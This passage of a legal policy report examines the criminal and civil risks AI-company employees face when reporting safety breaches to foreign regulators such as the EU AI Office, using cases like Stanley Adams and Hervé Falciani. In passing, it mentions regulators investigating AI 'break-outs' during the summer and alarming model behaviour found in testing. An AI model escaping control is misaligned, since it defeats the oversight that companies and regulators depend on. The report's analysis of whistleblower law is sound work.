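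| China: Data Security Law, Article 36 | Data stored in China | Foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies | None stated | None |
| China: Criminal Law, Article 111 | State secrets and "intelligence" | Anyone outside China | Knew or should have known that the matter concerned national security and interests | None |
| China: Criminal Law, Article 219-1 | Commercial secrets | Anyone outside China | Deliberate disclosure | None |

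The American and British offences are the most alike. Both require a link to a foreign government, so telling a domestic authority is much safer. The French statute is the mildest. It is also milder than Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which protects business secrets themselves from foreign authorities. China's criminal offences are the broadest because the recipient can be anyone abroad.

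More than one of these laws can apply to the same person. Suppose a French citizen works in London for an American AI company and sends its confidential test methods to California's attorney general, solely to report a suspected breach of Californian law. American trade secret law gives her immunity because she told a state official in confidence. But British law treats that official as part of a foreign power, and she could still face up to 14 years in a British prison. The French statute also applies to her because of her citizenship, although an American company's test methods are unlikely to affect essential French interests.

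## What happened to employees who reported companies to foreign authorities?

Stanley Adams, Bradley Birkenfeld, Hervé Falciani and Raphaël Halet gave genuine inside information about companies in Switzerland and Luxembourg to people in other countries, and courts convicted all four. None of them worked in AI, but their cases are a better guide to the risks of a safety report than Linwei Ding's, because he took Google's secrets for his own business.

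| Person and company | Who received the information | Charge | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, Hoffmann-La Roche | The European Commission | Economic espionage and betraying trade secrets (Switzerland) | One year in prison, suspended; later, damages from the Commission | Documents that the Commission gave Roche identified him |
| Birkenfeld, UBS | American authorities | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | 40 months in prison; later, a $104 million reward | Prosecutors said he had hidden his own part in a client's tax evasion |
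| Falciani, HSBC | French and later Spanish authorities | Aggravated economic espionage (Switzerland) | Five years in prison, which he has not served | Spain, where police found him, refused to extradite him |
| Halet, PwC | A French journalist | Theft, breach of professional secrecy and related offences (Luxembourg) | €1,000 fine; later, a ruling that it violated his rights | The public interest outweighed the harm |

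### Stanley Adams and the vitamin documents

Adams, a Maltese citizen, was a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel. In February 1973 he wrote to Albert Borschette, the European commissioner for competition, about practices he believed broke European competition law. Fabri's *The Price of Whistle blowing* quotes his request "not to let my name be connected with this matter". Adams added that he would soon leave Roche to start a meat-processing business near Rome and would then be willing to testify in court.

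According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Stanley George Adams v Commission* (1985), Adams met two Commission officials in Brussels in April 1973 and sent them photocopies of many internal Roche documents, including 14 "Management Information" notes and a letter from the chairman to the directors. He left Roche that October and moved to Italy the following spring.

The Commission wanted Roche to confirm that the documents were genuine. In October 1974 its officials visited Roche subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels and asked for the company's own copies, but the staff denied knowing anything about them. The officials then handed over copies of what Adams had sent, after covering the marks and handwritten notes that they thought might reveal the source. Roche's staff confirmed that the documents were real, and the company could now work out who was likely to have had them.

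On 8 November a lawyer for Roche visited the Commission and offered a deal. If the Commission identified the informant, Roche would provide the information the investigation needed and would not seek a prosecution. Otherwise, Roche would file a criminal complaint for economic espionage under a Swiss law, which the lawyer explained to the officials. The Commission refused to name anyone, but its officials thought the threat was a bluff and did not try to warn Adams. In December the lawyer filed a complaint against persons unknown and named Adams as the main suspect.

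Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December 1974 as he drove his family across the border from Italy. They held him in solitary confinement and did not let him contact his family. They also questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January. Adams was released on bail on 21 March 1975, after 80 days. In April, Time reported that two senior European officials also faced a threat of arrest if they entered Switzerland.

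On 9 June 1976 the Commission found that Roche had broken the law and fined it the equivalent of about 1.1 million Deutschmarks for contracts and loyalty rebates that tied customers to buying all or most of their vitamins from the company. Three weeks later, on 1 July, a court in Basel convicted Adams in his absence of "persistent economic espionage" and "persistent betrayal of trade secrets". According to *Report on the Adams case* (Donnez, 1980), he received a suspended one-year sentence, lost his bail money and was banned from living in Switzerland for five years. An appeal court lifted the ban but upheld the rest, and Switzerland's highest court dismissed his final appeal in May 1978.

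In February 1979 the European Court of Justice upheld most of the Commission's findings against Roche but cut the fine by a third, partly because the company had agreed early on to change its contracts. The ruling did not affect Adams's conviction.

### Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code

The Swiss Criminal Code's *Art. 273 Industrial espionage* (1937) forbids making a manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign official agency, organisation or private enterprise, or seeking one out in order to do so. The penalty is now up to three years in prison or a fine, and in serious cases at least one year in prison.

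The offence dates from August 1914, when the Swiss government issued a wartime decree against spying for foreign powers. According to Donnez, the decree was mainly meant to stop the German government from finding out about Germans' bank accounts in Switzerland. A second decree followed in 1935, when Nazi Germany was Switzerland's neighbour, and the criminal code then took over its rule on economic espionage. The Bundesstrafgericht was already reading the 1935 decree broadly in *Schweiz. Bundesanwaltschaft gegen Bodmer und Mitangeklagte* (1939), where it held that a trade secret could be any fact of economic life that someone had a legitimate interest in keeping secret.

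Switzerland's criminal code lists economic espionage among crimes against the state, even when the secret belongs to a private company. In the Duval case of the late 1940s, Switzerland's highest court reasoned that the state had to protect the Swiss economy against outside forces because other countries' economies were turning inward. It therefore considered harming one Swiss company by passing its secrets abroad an attack on the country's general interests.

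This reasoning made it hard for Adams to argue that Roche had broken the law. The Basel court accepted that the company's interest in keeping its practices secret was worth protecting. A ruling summarised in *BGE 101 IV 312*, a page on the Swiss data law website datenrecht, similarly held that conduct that breaches a contract may deserve secrecy.

Article 273 is still in force, and it could matter to AI employees because several American AI companies have offices in Zurich. Suppose the researcher in the worked example had a Swiss contract and sent the EU AI Office only item A, the statement that her company released the model without the risk evaluation. American courts probably would not treat that fact as a trade secret, but a Swiss court might. Under a later ruling quoted by datenrecht, the term covers all facts of economic life that Switzerland has a legitimate interest in keeping from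 foreign countries. Sending the message from Brussels would not help her either. CMS's *Selling Swiss bank customers' confidential data* describes a decision in which Switzerland's highest court confirmed that Article 273 applies to offences committed anywhere in the world.

### What the European Parliament demanded

In 1972, Switzerland signed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, which said that abuse of a dominant market position was incompatible with fair trade between the two. In March 1980, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee argued that Switzerland could not treat such an abuse as a secret worth protecting, because it had promised to help end such abuses and to supply all relevant information about them. The Swiss government also had the legal power not to prosecute Adams, but chose not to use it.

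The committee wanted the Commission to:

- ask Switzerland for an amnesty for Adams
- pay him compensation and ask Italy, where he was living, to help him
- obtain firm assurances that Switzerland would not prosecute anyone else for exposing a breach of the agreement

The committee's argument is persuasive about Roche's interest in secrecy but weaker about Adams's right to hand over documents. The agreement required governments to exchange information through a joint committee, but it did not authorise an employee to send a company's files to one of the parties. Donnez conceded that Adams's conduct in itself might have justified a conviction for betraying trade secrets. The critics also had a stake in the outcome, since the Community had benefited from what Adams did.

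The Commission paid Adams £25,000 in May 1980 without admitting a legal duty to do so, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1984). When a member of the European Parliament asked about the assurances in 1979, the Commission replied that Switzerland had made no such declaration, but that regular contact between the two sides should prevent another case.

Adams later sued the Commission for failing to make Switzerland comply with the agreement, and lost. In *Adams v Commission*, the European Court of Justice held in 1985 that whether to take a dispute to the joint committee was a political decision, which an individual could not challenge. An informant who helps a foreign regulator therefore cannot count on being able to make the regulator defend him against his own government.

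### Was the Commission liable for exposing him?

On the same day, in Case 145/83, the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate Adams for half the damage he suffered from being identified.

The court rejected the Commission's argument that it owed him no confidentiality once he had left Roche and offered to testify openly. The Community's founding treaty required its staff to protect professional secrets, and the court held that this covered information from individuals, particularly when they volunteered it and asked for anonymity. An offer to give evidence in court, under a court's safeguards, did not release the Commission from its duty.

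The court did not blame the Commission for a senior official's confirmation to Roche's lawyer, in February 1975, that Adams was the informant. Adams had already admitted it to the police, and the Commission had received an anonymous letter, sent at his instigation, asking it to help him. It could hardly have intervened without confirming who he was. Giving Roche the altered copies was more serious, because they led to Adams's arrest and became evidence against him. The court called it imprudent to do this without consulting him, but did not decide whether it was enough to make the Commission liable.

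The Commission was liable because it failed to warn him. After the lawyer's visit on 8 November 1974, the Commission knew that Roche was determined to find the informant and which law Roche planned to use. It therefore had to take "every possible step to warn the applicant" and to ask him how to respond to Roche's offer. It didn't have his address, but it knew that he planned to start a meat business near Rome. It let almost a month pass without looking for him.

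The court halved Adams's damages because it found that he had been careless too. He had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him, although he was in the best position to know, and he had not asked how it would use them. He had also returned to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe, although he should have known that Swiss law put him at risk.

Fabri, a Maltese legal scholar, calls this reduction "outrageous". He argues that an informant has no right to follow a confidential investigation and is wise to keep contact to a minimum. He is surely right that Adams could not have demanded progress reports. The court's point about the documents is harder to dismiss, since the officials might have acted differently if Adams had told them in one sentence who received the documents at Roche. But even if both sides made mistakes, splitting the blame equally seems harsh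 on Adams, because only the Commission knew that Roche had threatened to prosecute.

Payment also took time. The court gave the two sides nine months to agree on an amount, and Hansard (1986) shows that the Commission was still studying Adams's figures seven months after the judgment. Fabri's sources give different figures for what Adams finally received, £200,000 and about £500,000.

### Bradley Birkenfeld

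Birkenfeld was an American banker at UBS in Geneva who helped wealthy Americans keep money in undeclared accounts. In 2007 he told the US Justice Department how the business worked, and he also spoke to the Senate, the tax authorities and the SEC. From a Swiss point of view, he was revealing a Swiss bank's secrets to a foreign government, but it was the American government that imprisoned him.

Prosecutors refused Birkenfeld's request for immunity and charged him with conspiracy to defraud the United States over his work for a California property developer who had hidden about $200 million abroad. He pleaded guilty in 2008 and was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2009. A prosecutor told the judge that the government would probably never have uncovered the UBS scheme without Birkenfeld, and that he would probably not have faced charges if he had been open about his own role. His supporters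 say he gave the developer's name to the Senate and had asked the Justice Department for a subpoena because Swiss law forbade him to name clients voluntarily.

UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the American case. In September 2012, weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million for his information.

His case is a warning to an AI employee who took part in what she reports, for example by approving a release she knew had skipped a required test. The EU AI Office can fine companies but cannot imprison anyone. Other authorities might still use her report against her, and neither a reward nor protection for reporting would give her immunity for her own offences.

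### Hervé Falciani

Falciani, a French and Italian citizen, worked on computer systems at HSBC's private bank in Geneva and copied data on tens of thousands of its clients. After Swiss police questioned him in December 2008, he left for France. French authorities obtained the data, used it to pursue tax evaders, and later shared it with other governments, including Spain's.

Falciani's motives are disputed. Swiss prosecutors said he had first tried to sell the data in Lebanon under a false name. He denied that he was after money and said he wanted to expose the bank.

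Spanish police arrested him in Barcelona in 2012 at Switzerland's request. He spent several months in custody, but in 2013 Spain's National Court refused to extradite him. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and the judges found that Spanish law did not punish someone for giving the authorities evidence of suspected crimes at a bank. In 2015 a Swiss court convicted him in his absence under Article 273, as Adams had been, but gave him a far heavier sentence of five years. Spain arrested him again in 2018 and again refused to extradite him.

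Falciani is free because he was in a country that did not regard his disclosure as a crime and had benefited from it. He is safe only where the local courts take the same view. A researcher who reports her American employer while living in Europe might also defeat an extradition request, but she could still be arrested when she went home.

### Raphaël Halet and the European human rights test

Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a French television journalist 16 documents, most of them tax returns of multinational companies. The documents helped show how these companies reduced their taxes through Luxembourg, in what became known as the LuxLeaks affair. Although Halet did not report to a foreign authority, his case matters here because it produced the most detailed European ruling on when the right to free expression protects an employee who breaks a duty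 of secrecy.

A Luxembourg appeal court fined Halet €1,000. It accepted that there was some public interest in the documents, but thought that they added too little to what was already known to justify the harm to PwC. In February 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's own court, ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It applied six criteria that it had first set out in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008):

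- whether he had another effective way to raise the matter
- whether the information was authentic
- whether he acted in good faith
- the public interest in the information
- the harm that the disclosure caused
- the severity of the penalty

The court weighs these criteria together. It accepted that Halet could go straight to the media because the tax practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so an internal complaint would have achieved little. The balance between the public interest and the harm decided the case. The judges thought the tax returns of well-known companies contributed to an important debate about tax, even though it had already begun. The harm to PwC and its clients was real but did not outweigh that contribution. Even a small fine was a disproportionate penalty because criminal convictions discourage others from speaking.

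This test might have helped Adams. Switzerland had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights about a month before his arrest. His documents were genuine, he had asked for no reward, and probably no Swiss authority could have enforced the Community's competition law. But he did not complain to the human rights body in Strasbourg until 1982, and it rejected his case the following year because he had filed too late.

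The Convention binds 46 countries, including Switzerland, France and Britain, but not the United States or China. An engineer prosecuted in London for reporting to a foreign regulator could therefore rely on the *Halet* criteria, even though the National Security Act contains no public interest defence. The criteria would favour her if she had sent a statement about a missing test, but much less so if she had sent the model's weights. However, British courts would probably decide her case first, and Halet waited more than six years after his first conviction for the final ruling.

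### How common is retaliation?

A few famous cases cannot show how often whistleblowers suffer. Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND tried to measure this more systematically in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to answer 58 questions about the person, the organisation and what happened.

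Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the study faced retaliation. The figure is a range because some cases were unclear. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half, but improved the careers of at least 17%.

The study's sample favours famous cases and includes only reports that succeeded, as its authors acknowledge. About three quarters of the cases were American, and the published percentages do not separate reports to foreign authorities from reports to domestic ones. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common in prominent whistleblower cases, but an AI employee cannot use it to estimate her own chance of retaliation.

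The four cases above are also famous. The SEC has paid awards to many people outside the United States, most of them anonymous, so some people evidently report to a foreign authority without ending up in court at home, but nobody knows how many.

### What carries over to AI

A researcher may not be safe even if the regulator proves her right. Adams's conviction stood even after Europe's highest court had confirmed most of the case against Roche, because his guilt under Article 273 did not depend on whether the company had behaved lawfully. The American economic espionage statute has no exception for accurate reports either, but it has a "benefit" requirement that Article 273 lacks, so Adams's conviction is weak evidence of how an American court would interpret that requirement.

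The AI Office could face the same problem as the officials who visited Roche in 1974, because it may need to confront a company with what an informant has said. If the researcher sends item A, the office can ask the company for all its risk evaluations of the model, as any regulator might. If she sends item B, the internal test report, and an official quotes it or shows the company a copy, the company can check who opened that version of the file, even if the official has blacked out the names.

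The 1985 judgment protects an informant more than the office's voluntary promise of confidentiality does, because the court based the Commission's duty on the treaty, and the EU's current treaty has a similar rule on professional secrecy. If the office accepts a report from someone who asks for anonymity and then carelessly reveals her identity, she can probably sue for damages, but damages would not undo a dismissal or a conviction in California.

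The office's anonymous inbox also solves a problem the Commission had with Adams, since officials can warn an informant without knowing her name or address, as long as she keeps checking the inbox. Given why the court halved Adams's damages, she would also be wise to say in her first message which details could identify her, and to ask the office to consult her before it shows the company anything she sent.

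## What can an employee lawfully tell a foreign regulator today?

An employee can usually tell a foreign regulator that her company broke a rule, and name the document that would show it, without committing a crime. She can also give the details to an American authority that may pass them on, point the regulator to published material, or ask a lawyer to check what she plans to send, though the safest options tend to be the least useful to the regulator.

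### A report without secrets

A report can leave out secrets if the regulator has the power to obtain them itself. The researcher in San Francisco could write that her company released the model in the EU, that it never did the risk evaluation the AI Act requires, and that its technical documentation will show this. She would be reporting item A and adding where to find the evidence. That addition reveals nothing confidential, because the Act requires makers of such models to document how they evaluated them and what they found. She could refer to the documentation by its legal description, since a file's internal title might reveal a project or a technique.

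Other breaches are just as easy to describe. The Act requires makers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about one involving the software service RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An insider at any company could report a similar omission in two sentences, although the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

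Since 2 August 2026, the office has had three main powers to follow up such a report. First, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the Act's text. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. None of these requirements obliges the office to reveal that it received a tip.

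Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, if the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, lets the office ask for source code, weights and any level of access that the company gives its own staff. The office can also require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators look at.

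The EU AI Office's third power is to require changes. It can tell a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

A company can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for the breach itself, and also for refusing the office access or giving it misleading information. So a company that skipped an evaluation could also be fined for telling the office it had done one.

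The office has used the first power but is not publicly known to have used the others. In August it asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that makers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty the researcher's company neglected. An insider's report could therefore help the office check an answer it already has.

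OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's break-outs, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November its questions covered the number of incidents, any effects in the EU and the changes each company had made, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Stanciuc reports that in early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission was still assessing the replies.

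### Where a report without secrets can fail

The office may lack jurisdiction if the company has not released the model. The Commission says the duty to manage systemic risk runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act regulates products on the market (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

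The office may also lack the staff to follow up. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A team of that size can use a report that names one duty and one document much more easily than a general warning.

Confidentiality is another weak point. Once the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings in a case that could end in a fine, the company can ask for access to the file. Under the implementing regulation, a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the unredacted documents but may not show them to the company. Anyone who volunteers a document in the proceedings thereby agrees to this access. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to the person who supplied it.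 It is unclear how these rules fit with the whistleblower tool's promise to share identifying information only with the reporter's consent.

A report that leaves out secrets is far less useful to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to demand the missing records. The employee could still face dismissal and a contract claim, wherever she sends the report.

### An American authority that may share the report

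The researcher can give fuller evidence to an American agency that can legally pass it abroad, without losing her trade secret immunity or any protection she has against retaliation.

The SEC has the clearest power to share a whistleblower's information with a foreign regulator. Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act generally forbids the SEC to disclose information that could identify a whistleblower, but it may share that information with certain authorities, including foreign securities regulators and foreign law enforcement authorities, if it decides that doing so is necessary to carry out the Act's purposes and protect investors. The AI Office probably qualifies as a foreign law enforcement authority, because another section of the Act defines the term to include any foreign authority with power to investigate possible violations of law. The SEC could also find that sharing the information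 would protect investors, since a hidden breach that might cost a company 3% of its turnover matters to shareholders.

American agencies that receive the information from the SEC must protect the whistleblower's identity as strictly as the SEC does. A foreign authority need only give the assurances of confidentiality that the SEC considers appropriate. Those assurances may be adequate, but the whistleblower does not negotiate them and has no right to block the transfer.

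The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act against an AI company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share confidential material, including trade secrets, with foreign law enforcement agencies. The Act's definition of such an agency includes organisations made up of foreign states, so it fits the EU better than most American statutes do.

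The foreign agency must certify that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement. Its investigation must normally concern fraud, deception or practices substantially similar to those the FTC's own laws prohibit. A missing risk evaluation may not be similar enough by itself, but the argument that it is would be stronger if the company had told its customers that the evaluation took place. Congress last renewed the Act in 2020, extending it until September 2027.

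The FTC's certification rule protects the material but not the person who supplied it. The agency has no whistleblower program like the SEC's, which offers rewards and federal protection against retaliation. An employee in California who reports a breach of federal consumer law to the FTC would have to rely mainly on the state's Labor Code for protection.

Neither agency has to share anything, and an agency that distrusts European regulation may not want to help enforce it. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to comply with European law could itself break American law. The employee may also have no American violation to report. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly.

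### Cooperation between AI institutes

The American and British governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which their AI safety institutes would test models together and share information about risks. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

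The memorandum was designed for cooperation between governments, not reports from insiders. The researcher could confidentially report a suspected violation to CAISI and have trade secret immunity, because its staff are federal officials. But CAISI does not have to tell the British government about her report, and the memorandum gives her no rights if it does. The EU, the United States and Britain also belong to an international network of AI evaluators, which, according to Christoph, is developing shared testing methods and documentation standards. That work could make one country's test results more useful in another, but it does not create a channel for individual complaints.

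### Published information

An employee can also send a foreign regulator an analysis of what her company has already published. For example, she could point out that the company promised a certain test in its safety framework but never mentioned it in its report on the released model. Neither trade secret law nor the export rules cover published facts.

The analysis must actually rest on public material. If a newspaper reports that the company skipped a test, the employee can send the article to a regulator in Brussels, but she discloses something new if she adds that the article is correct. Someone with a security clearance has to be even more careful, because classified information stays classified after a leak. Any non-disparagement agreement still applies.

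An employee cannot make a secret safe to send to a regulator by publishing it first. Posting it would itself be an unauthorised disclosure, probably to a far larger audience, and could increase the damages by destroying the secret's value. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted church texts online. A federal judge in California held that he could not use his own improper postings to argue that the texts were no longer secret, but could rely on the fact that other people had already made them public, if they had. An employee who finds her company's leaked code on a public website is therefore in a better position than the person who put it there, but her contract may still restrict what she says about it.

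### Advice from a lawyer

The trade secret immunity allows an employee to show a lawyer the secret material, so the lawyer can check the wording of a report before the employee sends it. The lawyer can also check the employee's contract and find out whether she should report to an American authority first. An employee who wants to send the SEC an anonymous tip and remain eligible for a reward needs a lawyer to submit it for her.

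AI employees can consult a lawyer for free. AIWI runs a contact hub that connects them with pro bono lawyers, anonymously if they wish, and advises them to consult one before they contact the AI Office. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit law firm, also represents whistleblowers without charge. AIWI offers technical expertise to support the lawyers, but an employee who gives a trade secret directly to a technical adviser may have no immunity, because the adviser is not an attorney. It is safer for her lawyer to decide what the adviser needs to see.

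The company's own lawyers are a poor substitute, because they represent the company and can tell its managers what she said. Even an independent lawyer's approval does not bind a court. A report that involves Californian employment law, export controls and the AI Act may also need more than one specialist, and she may not have time to consult them all if the danger is urgent.

### The risk in taking documents

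An employee can get into trouble for copying a document even if she never sends it to anyone, because the federal trade secret crimes cover copying, and her contract or company policy may forbid it.

How she gets the document also matters. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a database had not broken the federal computer crime law, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. An engineer is therefore probably safe from that charge if she opens a test report in a folder she may use, but not if she opens it with a colleague's password.

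Giving the copy only to a lawyer reduces the risk but does not remove it. Joyce Quinlan, a human resources manager in New Jersey, copied about 1,800 pages from her employer and gave them to her lawyers for a discrimination case. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the state's highest court restored a verdict in her favour. It accepted that the company could dismiss her for taking the documents, but not because her lawyers used one of them in the case. An employee who identifies a document that the regulator can request, instead of copying it, avoids this problem.

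### Which route is best?

This ranking assumes that the employee works in the United States, that the AI Office has jurisdiction and that nothing she sends is classified.

| Route | Legal risk (1 is lowest) | Usefulness to the AI Office (1 is highest) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an independent lawyer | 1 | 4 | The office learns nothing until someone contacts it |
| Send an analysis of published material | 2 | 3 | It may not reveal the breach |
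| Report to an American authority that may share | 3 | 2 | The authority may never share it |
| Send the office a report without secrets | 4 | 1 | The employer may dismiss her or sue |

The second and third most useful routes are close. Evidence that reached the foreign regulator through the SEC could be far more detailed than an analysis of published material, but the analysis is certain to arrive. The researcher could also combine routes by seeing a lawyer, giving an American authority the evidence of any violation of American law, and sending Brussels only the statement.

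For items A to D, the legal risk rises much faster than the value to the office.

| Item | Legal risk if she sends it to the AI Office | What the office gains | Lower-risk alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: statement of the missing evaluation | Little criminal risk; possible dismissal and contract claim | A reason to request documents | Ask a lawyer to check the wording |
| B: internal test report | Trade secret suit, possible espionage charge | Evidence to compare with the company's answers | Describe the report so that the office can request it |
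| C: training methods and code | High criminal and civil risk | Almost no proof of the breach | Leave the office to demand access if it needs it |
| D: model weights | The highest risk, with possible export penalties | Almost no proof of the breach | Leave the office to demand access if it needs it |

Item B is the only difficult choice. The office can demand the report, but a dishonest company might withhold it or supply an altered version, and a copy from an insider could expose that. Whether that justifies the risk depends on how likely the company is to lie to a regulator that can fine it for lying. The researcher can provide part of that benefit without sending the report by stating in item A which tests the company ran, if a lawyer agrees that the list contains no secrets. The office could then compare the list with the company's reply.

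## Which changes to national law would protect these reports?

Members of Congress have drafted three proposals to protect AI whistleblowers, but none would clearly protect a report to a foreign regulator. The proposals would forbid retaliation but would not give immunity from trade secret, export or espionage law. To protect reports to EU regulators, Congress would have to widen the existing trade secret immunity and restrict secrecy agreements, and the Commerce Department would have to adjust its export rules. A less ambitious option is an American office that receives safety reports and passes them on to foreign regulators.

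### The three American proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and contractors for reporting:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
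- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

The danger category matters most because it does not require a breach of any law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares AI with the file-sharing service Napster. In 1999, nobody was sure whether Napster was legal, and by the time the courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology. An AI employee who sees a danger may be similarly unsure whether it breaks the law.

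The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Unlike California's SB 53, the phrase sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But Bullock and Arnold expect it would not cover highly speculative fears about the future.

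An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. As under SB 53, once she showed that her report contributed to the punishment, the employer would have to justify it. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

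The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill takes its complaint procedure from an airline safety law that gives employees only 90 days to do this, so an employee who waited four months could lose the right both to complain and to sue.

The bill's last action was its referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July, and ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) predicted no vote on a compromise until after the November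 elections. The defense bill was still pending on 17 November, when Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. The whistleblower amendment will become law only if the final text includes it.

The third proposal, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It has the same recipients and remedies as Grassley's bill but treats danger differently. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law, but the draft also protects any disclosure that is protected under the statute for federal employees. An employer could argue that a private engineer cannot make a disclosure under a statute written for civil servants. If that argument failed, the draft would be easier to use than Grassley's bill, because an employee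 would not have to show that her company had responded badly to the danger.

The draft would also create federal transparency rules for frontier developers, so employees could report breaches as violations of federal law. But another section would "federalize" state laws on AI model development, which could remove some of the protections SB 53 gives Californians.

### Could the recipient be a foreign regulator?

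Grassley's bill protects reports made outside the company to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and members and committees of Congress. The equivalent part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act includes the word "federal" before "regulatory or law enforcement agency", but the bill does not. An employee could argue that Congress left the word out on purpose and that the EU's AI Office is a regulatory agency.

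She would probably lose. The other outside recipients on the list are American, and courts tend to assume that Congress means American institutions, as the Supreme Court did in *Small*. If the missing word matters, its omission more likely adds state agencies to the list. Even that is uncertain, because Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general expressly.

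The subject of her report is another obstacle for the researcher in San Francisco. Her company broke the EU AI Act, which is not federal law. She could try to rely on the danger category, but she may be unable to point to a specific danger because her complaint is that nobody evaluated the model's risks.

Finally, the bill protects only a "lawful act", and it contains no immunity that would make an otherwise unlawful disclosure lawful. If sending the internal test report (item B) to Brussels is trade secret theft or an unlicensed export, the employer can dismiss her for it. At best, the bill might protect her for sending item A, the bare statement about the missing evaluation.

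### What critics want to add

Gitau and colleagues, who work at AIWI and at CARMA, a think tank on AI risk, support Grassley's bill but would strengthen it by removing the words "failure to appropriately respond". No comparable federal law contains the phrase, and it would make an employee prove both that a danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one.

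They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Without that change, a researcher who reports a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless she could also show a breach of federal law or a specific danger.

The bill also leaves out some outside testers, because it covers only people whom the employer pays and some evaluation organisations test models under unpaid partnerships. The company cannot dismiss these testers, but it can cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

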